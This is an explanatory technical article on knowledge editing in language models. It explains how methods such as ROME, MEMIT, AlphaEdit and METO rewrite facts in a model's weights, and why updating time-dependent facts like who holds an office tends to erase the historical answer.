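# Editing time-dependent facts inside language models, and the limits of knowledge editing

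## How a language model recalls a fact, and what makes a fact temporal

Knowledge editing is a group of techniques that change a trained language model's answers about chosen facts without retraining the model. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training on a large body of text sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights stay fixed after training, even when facts about the world change. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for targeted ways to change one answer or a few thousand.

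Facts that depend on time are hard to edit. Joe Biden was president of the United States until January 2025, when Donald Trump took over. An edit that makes a model answer "Trump" is only partly correct if the model also answers "Trump" when asked about 2023. Researchers disagree about how to make one model give both answers, and part of the disagreement stems from how a model recalls a fact.

### One prompt through a transformer

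Take the prompt "In 2023, the president of the United States was". The models discussed here are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Years often come apart at this stage: OLMo 2, an open model, splits "2002" into "200" and "2", as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. From there on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for position $i$ and layer $l$ as

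$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is the contribution of the attention heads and $m$ is the contribution of the MLP layer.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then copies a weighted mix of their information to the current position. Information flows only forwards, so the position of "States" can receive information from "2023" and "president" but cannot send any back. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time.

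After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position, here "was", to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If recall has worked, "Joe" or "Biden" has the highest probability. The answer that an editor wants to change is therefore a probability distribution over the next token, and an edit succeeds in the narrowest sense when the new name becomes more probable than the old one.

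### MLP layers as stores of keys and values

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Leaving out a normalisation step, it computes

$$k = \sigma\big(W_{fc}\,(a + h)\big), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,k .$$

In 2021 Geva and colleagues observed that a feed-forward layer can act as a memory: the first matrix produces a key, and the second returns the corresponding value. They attributed this to individual neurons, whereas Meng and colleagues treat the whole second matrix as one linear memory. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, the memory is the matrix $W$ that minimizes the squared error between $WK$ and $V$, so that $WK \approx V$.

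On this reading, when the model processes the last token of "United States", the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ is a key for the country, and the vector that comes out carries properties of the country, possibly including who governs it. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues built on this picture, changes the matrix so that one chosen key returns a new value. Because keys overlap, changing the matrix's output for one key also slightly changes its output for similar keys, which is one source of editing's side effects.

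### Causal tracing

The evidence for looking at MLP layers at the last token of the subject comes from causal tracing, a procedure that runs the same prompt three times. Meng and colleagues use the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter records every internal activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
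3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts one activation, at one token and one layer, back to its value from the clean run, and lets everything downstream follow from that.

Write $P[o]$ for the probability of the right object in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ for the corrupted run and $P_{*,\text{restored}}[o]$ for the restored run. The total effect of the noise is $P[o] - P_*[o]$. The indirect effect of the activation is

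$$IE = P_{*,\text{restored}}[o] - P_*[o].$$

As a made-up example, if "Seattle" has probability 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after one clean activation is restored, the total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect of that activation is 0.35. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where restoring a clean activation does most to bring back the answer.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. They found the expected strong site just before the prediction, but also a new, earlier one in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where restoring a single state recovered 8.7 points on average. At that token, the average effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When they held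 the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values, restoring clean states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not remove the effect.

They conclude that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The measurements support the claim about MLP layers for undated facts in that model. But an indirect effect measures how much of an answer one clean state can restore when the subject is otherwise corrupted with noise, so it does not show that the fact is stored only in that layer's weights.

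### Where the year comes in

Those experiments used prompts without dates. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about where a model combines the year with the subject when a prompt includes a date.

In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) corrupted the subject tokens and the time tokens separately in Llama 3 8B, across 500 dated facts that the model answered correctly. Restoring the MLP output of layer 4 at the subject's last token gave an indirect effect of 0.549 when the subject was corrupted, but restoring MLP outputs at that token did almost nothing when the year was corrupted. Attention instead carried information about the year directly to the final position, with an indirect effect of 0.356 at layer 10. The state of the subject's last token was also similar under an old and a new year, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 across layers 4 to 8 (a value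 of 1 means that two vectors point the same way). In their account, the model retrieves the subject without regard to time and applies the year later.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, found that the subject's state contains information about the year. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ran prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with two different years, then copied the state of the subject's last token from one run into the other. This raised the logit of the club for the copied year, lowered the logit of the club for the original year, and barely changed the logits of clubs from other years. A general "year" component estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so most of it is specific to that subject in that year.

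They also confirmed the direct path from the year to the final position, where MLP layers high in the network use the date to raise the score of one object over others. When the model could use only one of the two paths, either one raised the right answer's score, and the two gains roughly added up to the gain from using both. Of the prompts that gained from at least one path, 73 to 82 percent gained from both.

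These results conflict less than they seem to. The copied state had its largest effect in the middle layers, while Huang and colleagues found nearly identical states in layers 4 to 8 of a 32-layer model. Even at a cosine of 0.97, two vectors of equal length differ by about a quarter of their length, which could be enough to encode a year. The copying experiment tests more directly whether the subject's state carries the date, and it gave the same result in four models, so the state probably does carry it. This holds for English prompts in which the year comes before the subject, since the subject's state cannot contain information from a year that appears later. Niwa and colleagues also always put the relation after the subject, so they did not test prompts like the one about the president, where most of the relation comes before the subject.

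### Facts with a start and an end

Editing research usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, add two dates, and a temporal fact then has five parts:

- (United States, president, Joe Biden, 2021, 2025)
- (United States, president, Donald Trump, 2025, –)

The end date stays empty while the fact holds. For the question of who is US president, Biden is now the historical answer and Trump the current one. A year can be too coarse to tell them apart, because both men were president in 2025. Niwa and colleagues exclude every year with more than one right answer. Huang and colleagues date their facts to the day but run their main experiments by year.

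Yin and colleagues also distinguish corrections from updates, which earlier editing work had treated as the same job. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Sydney was never the capital, so a correction can replace the answer for every date. When the presidency passes from Biden to his successor, however, the record of Biden's presidency remains true but gains an end date, and a new record begins. After this update, the model's answers to prompts about 2022 or 2023 should stay the same, while its answers to prompts about 2026, or prompts that name no date, should change. If the update erases the old answer, the model also loses the information it needs to say who held the office before. An editor that represents facts only as triples cannot distinguish an update from a correction, and Yin and colleagues built a benchmark, AToKe, to test for this loss.

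### Models trained on snapshots

The problem is older than these methods. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) pointed out that most language models learn from text collected at one moment, and they built a test set, TempLAMA, to measure the effects. It has 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries covering nine relations, such as employer, head coach and head of government, for the years 2010 to 2020.

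Dhingra and colleagues trained versions of T5, a Google model, on news from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on those years and on 2019 and 2020. None of the models could supply a fact that had changed after the training period. Within that period, a model trained without dates mixed up facts from different years and tended to give whichever name was most prominent overall. It wrongly named Theresa May as head of the British government in 2011 and Michael Bloomberg as mayor of New York in 2016. Putting the year in front of each training text helped modestly. On a scale from 0 to 100 for word overlap with the right answer, the score for 2010 to 2018 rose from 28.1 to 29.6, and the score for the two unseen years rose from 19.8 to 22.2. Dhingra and colleagues attributed the improvement on the unseen years to facts that had not changed. They also found that further training on new articles alone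 made the models forget the past, which is the same loss that a careless edit causes for a single fact.

### Prompts that name no date

If a prompt leaves out the year, the model's answer depends on a default year set by its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this default year in two ways. They gave models openings such as "In 2019 there" and looked for the first year at which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was". In 13 models without instruction training, that year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. They also asked models for the current year, and the answer depended mostly on the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

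Researchers trained a small OLMo 2 model to use a date in its instructions, then announced a new current year. The model stated the new year correctly for 94.6 percent of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verb tense changed to match in 1.7 percent. The researchers also tried twice to infer a current year from factual questions, and neither attempt gave a clean result. We therefore can't safely assume that an undated question about a president behaves like the same question with this year's date, so temporal editing needs a separate score for each.

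### The tests

Before researchers tested dates, they scored editors on three tests: success on the edited prompt, success on paraphrases of it, and locality, which means that unrelated facts stay unchanged. In the table, the edit changes the president from Biden to Trump. An editor could score perfectly on all three tests even if the edited model no longer recalled that Biden was president in 2023, because none of them covers earlier values of the edited fact. The dated scores measure whether the model keeps those earlier values.

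| Test | Example prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt (efficacy) | The wording that the editor optimised | Trump |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words | Trump |
| Locality | "The president of France is" | The same as before the edit |
| Current dated score (CES) | "In 2026, the president of the United States is" | Trump |
| Historical dated score (HES) | "In 2023, the president of the United States was" | Biden |
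| Current undated score (CRS) | "The president of the United States is" | Trump |
| Joint score (TC) | The CES prompt and the HES prompt for the same fact | Trump and Biden, both correct |

The abbreviations stand for Current Explicit-time Score (CES), Historical Explicit-time Score (HES), Current Relative-time Score (CRS) and Temporal Consistency (TC). All four are percentages of facts or questions. TC, the joint score, is the strictest, and it can't be calculated from the separate scores. If CES and HES are both 60 percent, TC can be anywhere from 20 percent, if the failures are on different facts, to 60 percent, if they are on the same ones.

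Papers can use the same label for different measurements. Yin and colleagues edited the model on the CES question itself, so their CES is close to plain efficacy, and they added a paraphrased version as a fairer test. Their CRS questions contain words like "current", whereas Huang and colleagues use prompts with no time marker. Papers also differ in what they count as correct. Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful when the new object is more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both. Huang and colleagues require the model to output the right name, which is harder.

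Locality scores depend heavily on which facts the tester picks. On randomly chosen unrelated facts, Meng and colleagues found that every editor they tried scored between 23 and 25 percent, about the same as the unedited model. On facts about neighbouring subjects, such as other physicists after an edit about Pierre Curie, plain fine-tuning scored 40.4 percent, compared with 78.1 percent for the unedited model.

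Editing methods differ in what they change. Most rewrite the weights, at first to store a single new answer and later to store the old and new answers together. Others leave the stored facts alone and change which year the model answers for, either by acting on the attention heads that handle dates or by adding a vector while the model runs. A method can also store each dated answer separately, so that none has to overwrite another. Some researchers doubt that any of these methods revises what a model believes, however well it scores.

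## Rewriting a single fact in the weights

Locate-then-edit methods change the weights where a model appears to recall a fact. Meng and colleagues based the approach on their tracing results. If a middle MLP layer recalls a subject's properties at the last token of the subject's name, an editor only has to change one matrix's output for the key that the subject produces. The model should then give the new answer however a user words the question, and its answers about other subjects should stay the same because those subjects produce different keys.

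They also conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well, so editing one layer would be enough to change it. They based this partly on earlier work, which had found that swapping the order of transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little. They built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this account, and described it as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to keep a model up to date.

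### ROME's update, step by step

Suppose an edit should make "Trump" the answer to "The president of the United States is". The first step is to choose which layer to edit. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, Meng and colleagues use layer 18, the centre of the range where restoring MLP outputs had the most effect. They chose this layer from averaged traces and use it for every fact. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the default is layer 6, according to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). That paper doubts that tracing is a good guide to where to edit.

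The second step is to compute the key $k_*$ for the subject. The vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at "States" varies with the words before it, so ROME averages over several short texts that the model itself generates:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $x_j$ is a random prefix, and $k(\cdot)$ is the vector that enters the matrix at the subject's last token. The paper's main text gives the number of prefixes as 50, but its appendix gives 20. Leaving out the prefixes lowered ROME's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1. Each text ends with the subject, so the key does not contain the relation. An edit to the country's capital would use the same key as an edit to its president. The prefixes are random, so the key doesn't represent a particular year either.

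The relation and the new answer both have to come from the value $v_*$. To find it, ROME leaves the weights alone and searches for a vector $z$ that produces the right answer when it replaces the MLP output at the subject's last token. Write $P_z$ for the model's probabilities with that replacement and $P$ for its original probabilities. Then $v_*$ is the $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{KL}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\;\|\;P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

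The first term is small when the new object $o^*$ is probable after the prompt $p$. The second term is there to keep the edited model treating the United States as a country, because $v_*$ replaces everything this layer contributes about it. This term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, on a prompt $p'$ of the form "The United States is a". Gradient descent runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the total falls to 0.05, which means the new answer has a probability of about 95 percent if the second term is zero.

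The last step changes the matrix $W$ (short for $W_{proj}$) so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$. Many matrices would do this. ROME picks the one that fits the existing keys $K$ and values $V$ best:

$$\text{minimise } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_* .$$

Assume that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit. Then $WC = VK^T$, where $C = KK^T$ is, up to a constant, the uncentred covariance of the keys. It records which directions keys commonly take. Adding a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

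$$W'C = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T .$$

Subtracting the first equation leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Since $C$ is symmetric, and assuming that it has an inverse,

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T .$$

The constraint fixes $\Lambda$. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and requiring the result to be $v_*$ gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*} .$$

The denominator is a single number, and it cancels when the new matrix acts on the key:

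$$W'k_* = Wk_* + \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_* = v_* .$$

The keys that a model stored in training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 key vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The scale of $C$ doesn't matter, because multiplying it by a constant leaves $W'$ unchanged. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

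The update is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one. For any other key $k$, the output becomes

$$W'k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*} .$$

Every key gets the same change, multiplied by its own $\alpha$. This leaves a trace in the weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to identify the edited layer from that trace.

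### A two-dimensional example

Real keys have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the effect. Let the first output coordinate raise the score of "Biden" and the second the score of "Trump", and take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

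Before the edit, $Wk_* = (2, 0)$, which favours Biden. The denominator is 1, so $\Lambda = (0,2) - (2,0) = (-2, 2)$, and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

| Key | Output before | Output after | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited key (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 |
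| Orthogonal key (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Similar key (0.8, 0.6) | (1.6, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) | 0.8 |

The orthogonal key returns the same output as before. The similar key, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the edited one, gets 80 percent of the change, and its output now favours Trump too. This is the intended result if the similar key belongs to "America", but an error if it belongs to "Canada". The calculation is identical in both cases, so ROME depends on the model having similar keys for synonyms and different keys for other countries.

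The covariance affects how much the edit changes the outputs for other keys. Suppose the two coordinates of a key tend to be large together, so that $C$ has 2 on its diagonal and 1 off it. The edited key still returns exactly (0, 2), but $\alpha$ for the similar key falls from 0.8 to 0.5. However, $\alpha$ for (0, 1) goes from 0 to −0.5, so the edit now changes the output for a key at a right angle to $k_*$. Summed over the keys that $C$ describes, the squared change is a quarter smaller than under the first update. ROME minimises that total, but the output for an individual key can still change more than it would have under the first update.

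### CounterFact

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that became a standard benchmark for editors. Each record contains a false fact to insert, because a model may already assign a high probability to a true replacement, which makes the edit too easy. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It comes with two paraphrases, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and with ten prompts about other organisations in Ankara, whose answers should stay the same. Other prompts have the model write freely, for example about how to get to the headquarters, to check whether it uses the new location without being asked for it directly.

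The overall score is the harmonic mean of success on the edited prompt, on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects, so one poor result lowers it sharply. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 89.2. Plain fine-tuning of one layer scored 65.1, mostly because it also changed the model's answers about neighbouring subjects. Fine-tuning with a cap on how far each weight could move scored 66.9. It changed fewer of those answers, but the edit carried over to only 48.7 percent of paraphrases, compared with 96.4 percent for ROME.

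MEND, introduced in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), scored 57.9. It trains small auxiliary networks to turn the gradient from fine-tuning on one example into a more targeted weight change. After hours or days of training, each edit takes a fraction of a second.

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, consistent with the tracing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. The edit did not change its output for another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom it still wrongly placed in astronomy. The edits also had weaknesses that the main scores don't capture. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts from ROME and the capped fine-tuning found ROME's more consistent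 with the new fact but somewhat less fluent. Edits also work in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle does not change its answer when the prompt starts from Seattle's landmark. Changing that answer requires a second edit.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and applying it thousands of times ruins the model. On GPT-J, its results began to decline at 32 successive edits. After 10,000 edits, the new object was more probable than the old one in 50.2 percent of cases, roughly chance level.

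Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which calculates all the changes together. It drops the requirement that every new key return exactly its new value. With thousands of facts, exact constraints would probably conflict or badly damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains. MEMIT instead minimises one sum of squared errors over old and new associations. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $M_1$ the new values, the solution is

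$$\Delta = R K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0K_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T] .$$

$W_0$ is the old matrix, $\Delta$ is what the editor adds to it, and $R$ is the difference between the desired outputs and the old matrix's outputs. $C_0$ has the same role as ROME's $C$, and its weight $\lambda$, typically 15,000, sets how strongly the edit favors preserving old associations over storing new ones.

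In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity matrix, this formula moves the output for $k_*$ from (2, 0) only to (1, 1), halfway to the target. A larger $\lambda$ would move it less. As Meng and colleagues suggest, ROME's exact constraint probably explains why its edits carry over to paraphrases better than MEMIT's when there are only a few edits.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because tracing had pointed to a range of them and smaller weight changes tend to be safer. In GPT-J the range is layers 3 to 8. For each fact $i$, gradient descent finds a vector $z_i$ that would produce the new answer if it replaced the hidden state $h_i^L$ at the last of these layers, $L$. The editor then works upwards. At layer $l$ it asks the MLP to supply

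$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

on top of its present output, and it runs the model again before going on to the next layer. Layer 3 therefore aims at a sixth of the gap, layer 4 at a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 at all that is left. If an early layer falls short, the later ones can partly make up for it.

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's overall score was 85.8, compared with 50.3 for ROME and 67.6 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning succeeded slightly more often on the edited prompts, at 99.4 percent against 98.9, but the fine-tuned model could no longer write fluent text. MEMIT took about seven and a half hours to make all 10,000 edits. A second test used 10,000 true facts instead and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice. The model edited with MEMIT met that standard on 96.7 percent of the edited prompts.

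### AlphaEdit: keeping the update away from preserved keys

MEMIT balances new facts against old ones in a single sum, so every edit loses some accuracy on the old facts. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) argues that this loss grows with each batch of edits, until the model loses stored facts and finally breaks down. To prevent this, it allows only updates that have no effect on a chosen set of keys $K_0$, taken from 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

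A matrix $P$ enforces the restriction. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ are directions in the space of keys, and each eigenvalue measures how much the preserved keys use that direction. Fang and colleagues discard the directions in use, collect the rest as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and set $P = \hat U\hat U^T$. Since $PK_0 = 0$, any update of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 .$$

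The preserved keys return what they returned before, so the objective no longer needs a term to protect them. It keeps terms for the new facts, for the size of the update and for the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits. The solution, with MEMIT's formula for successive batches below it, is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^TP\,\big(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I\big)^{-1}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^T\,\big(K_pK_p^T + K_1K_1^T + K_0K_0^T\big)^{-1}$$

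The earlier example shows how this protection limits an edit. Suppose the only key to preserve is the similar key (0.8, 0.6). The update can then act only along the perpendicular direction, (0.6, −0.8). AlphaEdit's formula leaves the output for the similar key unchanged, but it moves the output for $k_*$ only about a quarter of the way to $v_*$. If the preserved keys spanned both dimensions, no edit would be possible. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for edits, but eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys and others that lie in the same directions.

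The table gives each method's CounterFact results in percent, with the score for neighbours before editing in brackets. The ROME figures come from separate single edits, while the others come from testing the model after all the edits.

| Method and model | Edits | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 7,500, one at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 (78.1) |
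| ROME, GPT-J | 2,000, one at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 (83.0) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 (83.5) |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 10,000 together | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 (81.6) |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 (89.5) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 (89.5) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 (83.1) |

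These results date from 2022 to 2024. The models are small and old, so the scores are weak evidence of how an editor would affect a current model, but researchers still build on the formulas in 2026.

AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model. On the edited prompts, it beat MEMIT by 33 points on Llama 3 but by only about one on GPT-J, where MEMIT reached 98.6 percent. The paper's headline average improvement of 36.7 percent is much larger than its reported gains over the best rival, which were 12.54 percent on edited prompts and 16.78 percent on paraphrases. The score on neighbours fell by almost 22 points on Llama 3, although in theory the projection leaves preserved knowledge unchanged. Either the keys of those neighbours lay partly outside the directions that the Wikipedia sample covered, or many small disturbances added up over 2,000 edits.

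### One object in place of another

A request to any of these editors, including MEND, names a subject, a relation and one new object. ROME optimises $v_*$ for the new object alone, and the difference $v_* - Wk_*$ removes the old output for the key as it adds the new one. MEMIT formally requires that no two requests in a batch give the same subject and relation different objects, so a batch that makes Trump president can't also make Biden president. Meng and colleagues removed such pairs from CounterFact before testing, and they say that their representation of facts does not cover temporal reasoning. AlphaEdit protects other facts from the edit, but not the old answer to the edited one. One of Fang and colleagues' examples of a stored fact is that the latest Olympic Games took place in Paris, which goes out of date when the next Games are held.

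Editing methods share an assumption that Huang and colleagues describe as wholesale replacement. This works for correcting an error, but not for updating a fact that was once true. After Yin and colleagues used ROME to update facts in GPT-J, the model correctly answered 99.99 percent of dated questions about the current facts but only 2.41 percent of those about the historical ones.

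## Writing the old and the new answer into the weights together

ROME's poor score on historical questions may be due to its edit request, which names only the new object, rather than to weight editing itself. Some researchers therefore still edit the weights, but they request the current answer under a new date and the historical answer under an old date. On this view, the same weights can hold both answers, and the year in the prompt determines which one the model gives.

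### Three kinds of update in AToKe

Yin and colleagues built AToKe from 8,820 chains of dated facts in YAGO, a public knowledge base, and used it to test editors on GPT-J. Each chain lists the successive objects of one subject and relation. Their example is a model whose training data stop in 2016, when Barack Obama was still in office. The benchmark covers three kinds of edit:

- A single edit ends Obama's term in 2017 and makes Donald Trump president from that year.
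- Repeated edits continue along the chain, ending Trump's term in 2021 and adding Joe Biden.
- An extending edit changes no name. It records that Biden, president as of 2022, is still president in 2023.

*Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) reprints the main results, which come from editing one chain at a time. The table shows the percentage of dated questions answered correctly. Rows marked "with METO" use the remedy Yin and colleagues propose.

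| Editor | Current, single edit | Historical, single edit | Current, repeated edits | Historical, repeated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.73 | 0.06 | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| MEND | 80.47 | 1.73 | 71.83 | 0.40 |
| ROME | 99.99 | 2.41 | 98.85 | 0.44 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 2.22 | 98.42 | 0.48 |
| MEND with METO | 83.26 | 30.14 | 70.52 | 28.65 |
| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 20.25 | 99.93 | 23.22 |
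| MEMIT with METO | 86.40 | 30.31 | 92.73 | 36.20 |

Without METO, models edited with ROME or MEMIT give almost all the current answers but almost none of the historical ones. A second update lowers the historical scores further, to below half a percent. Extending edits are easier, and ROME scored 99.93 percent on them, probably because the name stays the same.

These scores don't measure exactly how much the model forgot. A wrong historical answer counts as forgetting only if the model knew the right one before the edit, and Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models* that Yin and colleagues did not check this rigorously. Zhao and colleagues also found that 83 percent of the chains concern which team a player plays for.

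A test on newer facts and a newer model also found heavy losses, but with a different pattern. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) collected real changes from January 2024 to October 2025 and used them to update Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data end in December 2023. The model correctly answered 45.95 percent of questions about earlier events before editing, 10.81 percent after editing with ROME, and 25.23 percent after editing with MEMIT.

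Those historical questions cover events before 2024 in general, including who was the richest person in the world in March 2014, so they don't isolate the old value of an edited fact. The editing methods also failed to add the new facts. On questions that need only one dated fact from the new period, accuracy fell from 11.31 percent to 2.92 percent with ROME and 7.99 percent with MEMIT. In AToKe, new answers displaced old ones, whereas the edits that Liu and colleagues made seem to have damaged recall more generally. A better editing target might keep new answers from displacing old ones without preventing this broader damage.

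### METO: both facts, with their dates

METO (Multi-Editing with Time Objective) changes the request given to an existing editor but keeps that editor's method of calculating weight changes. It asks the editor to write both the historical fact and the current one, each with its period of validity. For the presidency, the editor receives Biden for 2021 to 2025 and Trump from 2025. METO also trains the model to predict the dates of each fact, so that the link between a name and its period is part of the target.

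MEMIT's historical score after a single edit rose from 2.22 to 30.31 percent, but its current score fell from 99.66 to 86.4. ROME's current score hardly changed, while its historical score rose only to 20.25. MEND's current and historical scores both rose, but its score on paraphrased current questions fell from 40.56 to 33.45. The best of these combinations answered little more than a third of historical questions correctly.

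A later comparison of editors by Huang and colleagues gives some indication of which of METO's two changes matters more. They gave MEMIT the historical and the current fact as two separate requests. On GPT-J, MEMIT then reached a joint score of 27.6 percent on real changes, almost the same as METO's 28.1 percent, so predicting dates seems to add little on that model once the historical fact is in the request. On Llama 3 8B, METO scored higher than MEMIT, 13.1 percent against 4.0, though both scores are low.

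### Why two requests can interfere

Both requests concern the same subject, so they produce nearly the same key. The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows what happens when the keys are identical. There, the key is (1, 0), the value (2, 0) favours Biden, the value (0, 2) favours Trump, and $C_0$ is the identity matrix. MEMIT now receives both values as targets for the one key. The matrix already returns (2, 0), so the two gaps to close are (0, 0) and (−2, 2), and the change in the output is

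$$\Delta k_* = \frac{(0,0) + (-2,2)}{1+2} = \left(-\tfrac{2}{3},\ \tfrac{2}{3}\right).$$

The new output is (4/3, 2/3), which still favours Biden. If MEMIT gave less weight to preserving old associations, the output would approach (1, 1), the average of the two targets. ROME instead makes each key return its value exactly, so if it applies the two requests in turn, the second cancels the first.

An average fails only if the rest of the network processes it the same way under every date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that later layers multiply the scores of Biden and Trump by 1 and 0.2 when the prompt names an old year, by 0.2 and 1 when it names a new year, and by 0.6 each when it names no year. A single vector could then produce different answers. Each pair in the table gives the resulting scores for Biden and Trump.

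| Stored vector | Old date | New date | No date | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 and 0.4 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1.2 | 2.48 |
| (1, 1) | 1 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 1 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 2.50 |
| (1, 2) | 1 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 2 | 0.6 and 1.2 | 1.90 |

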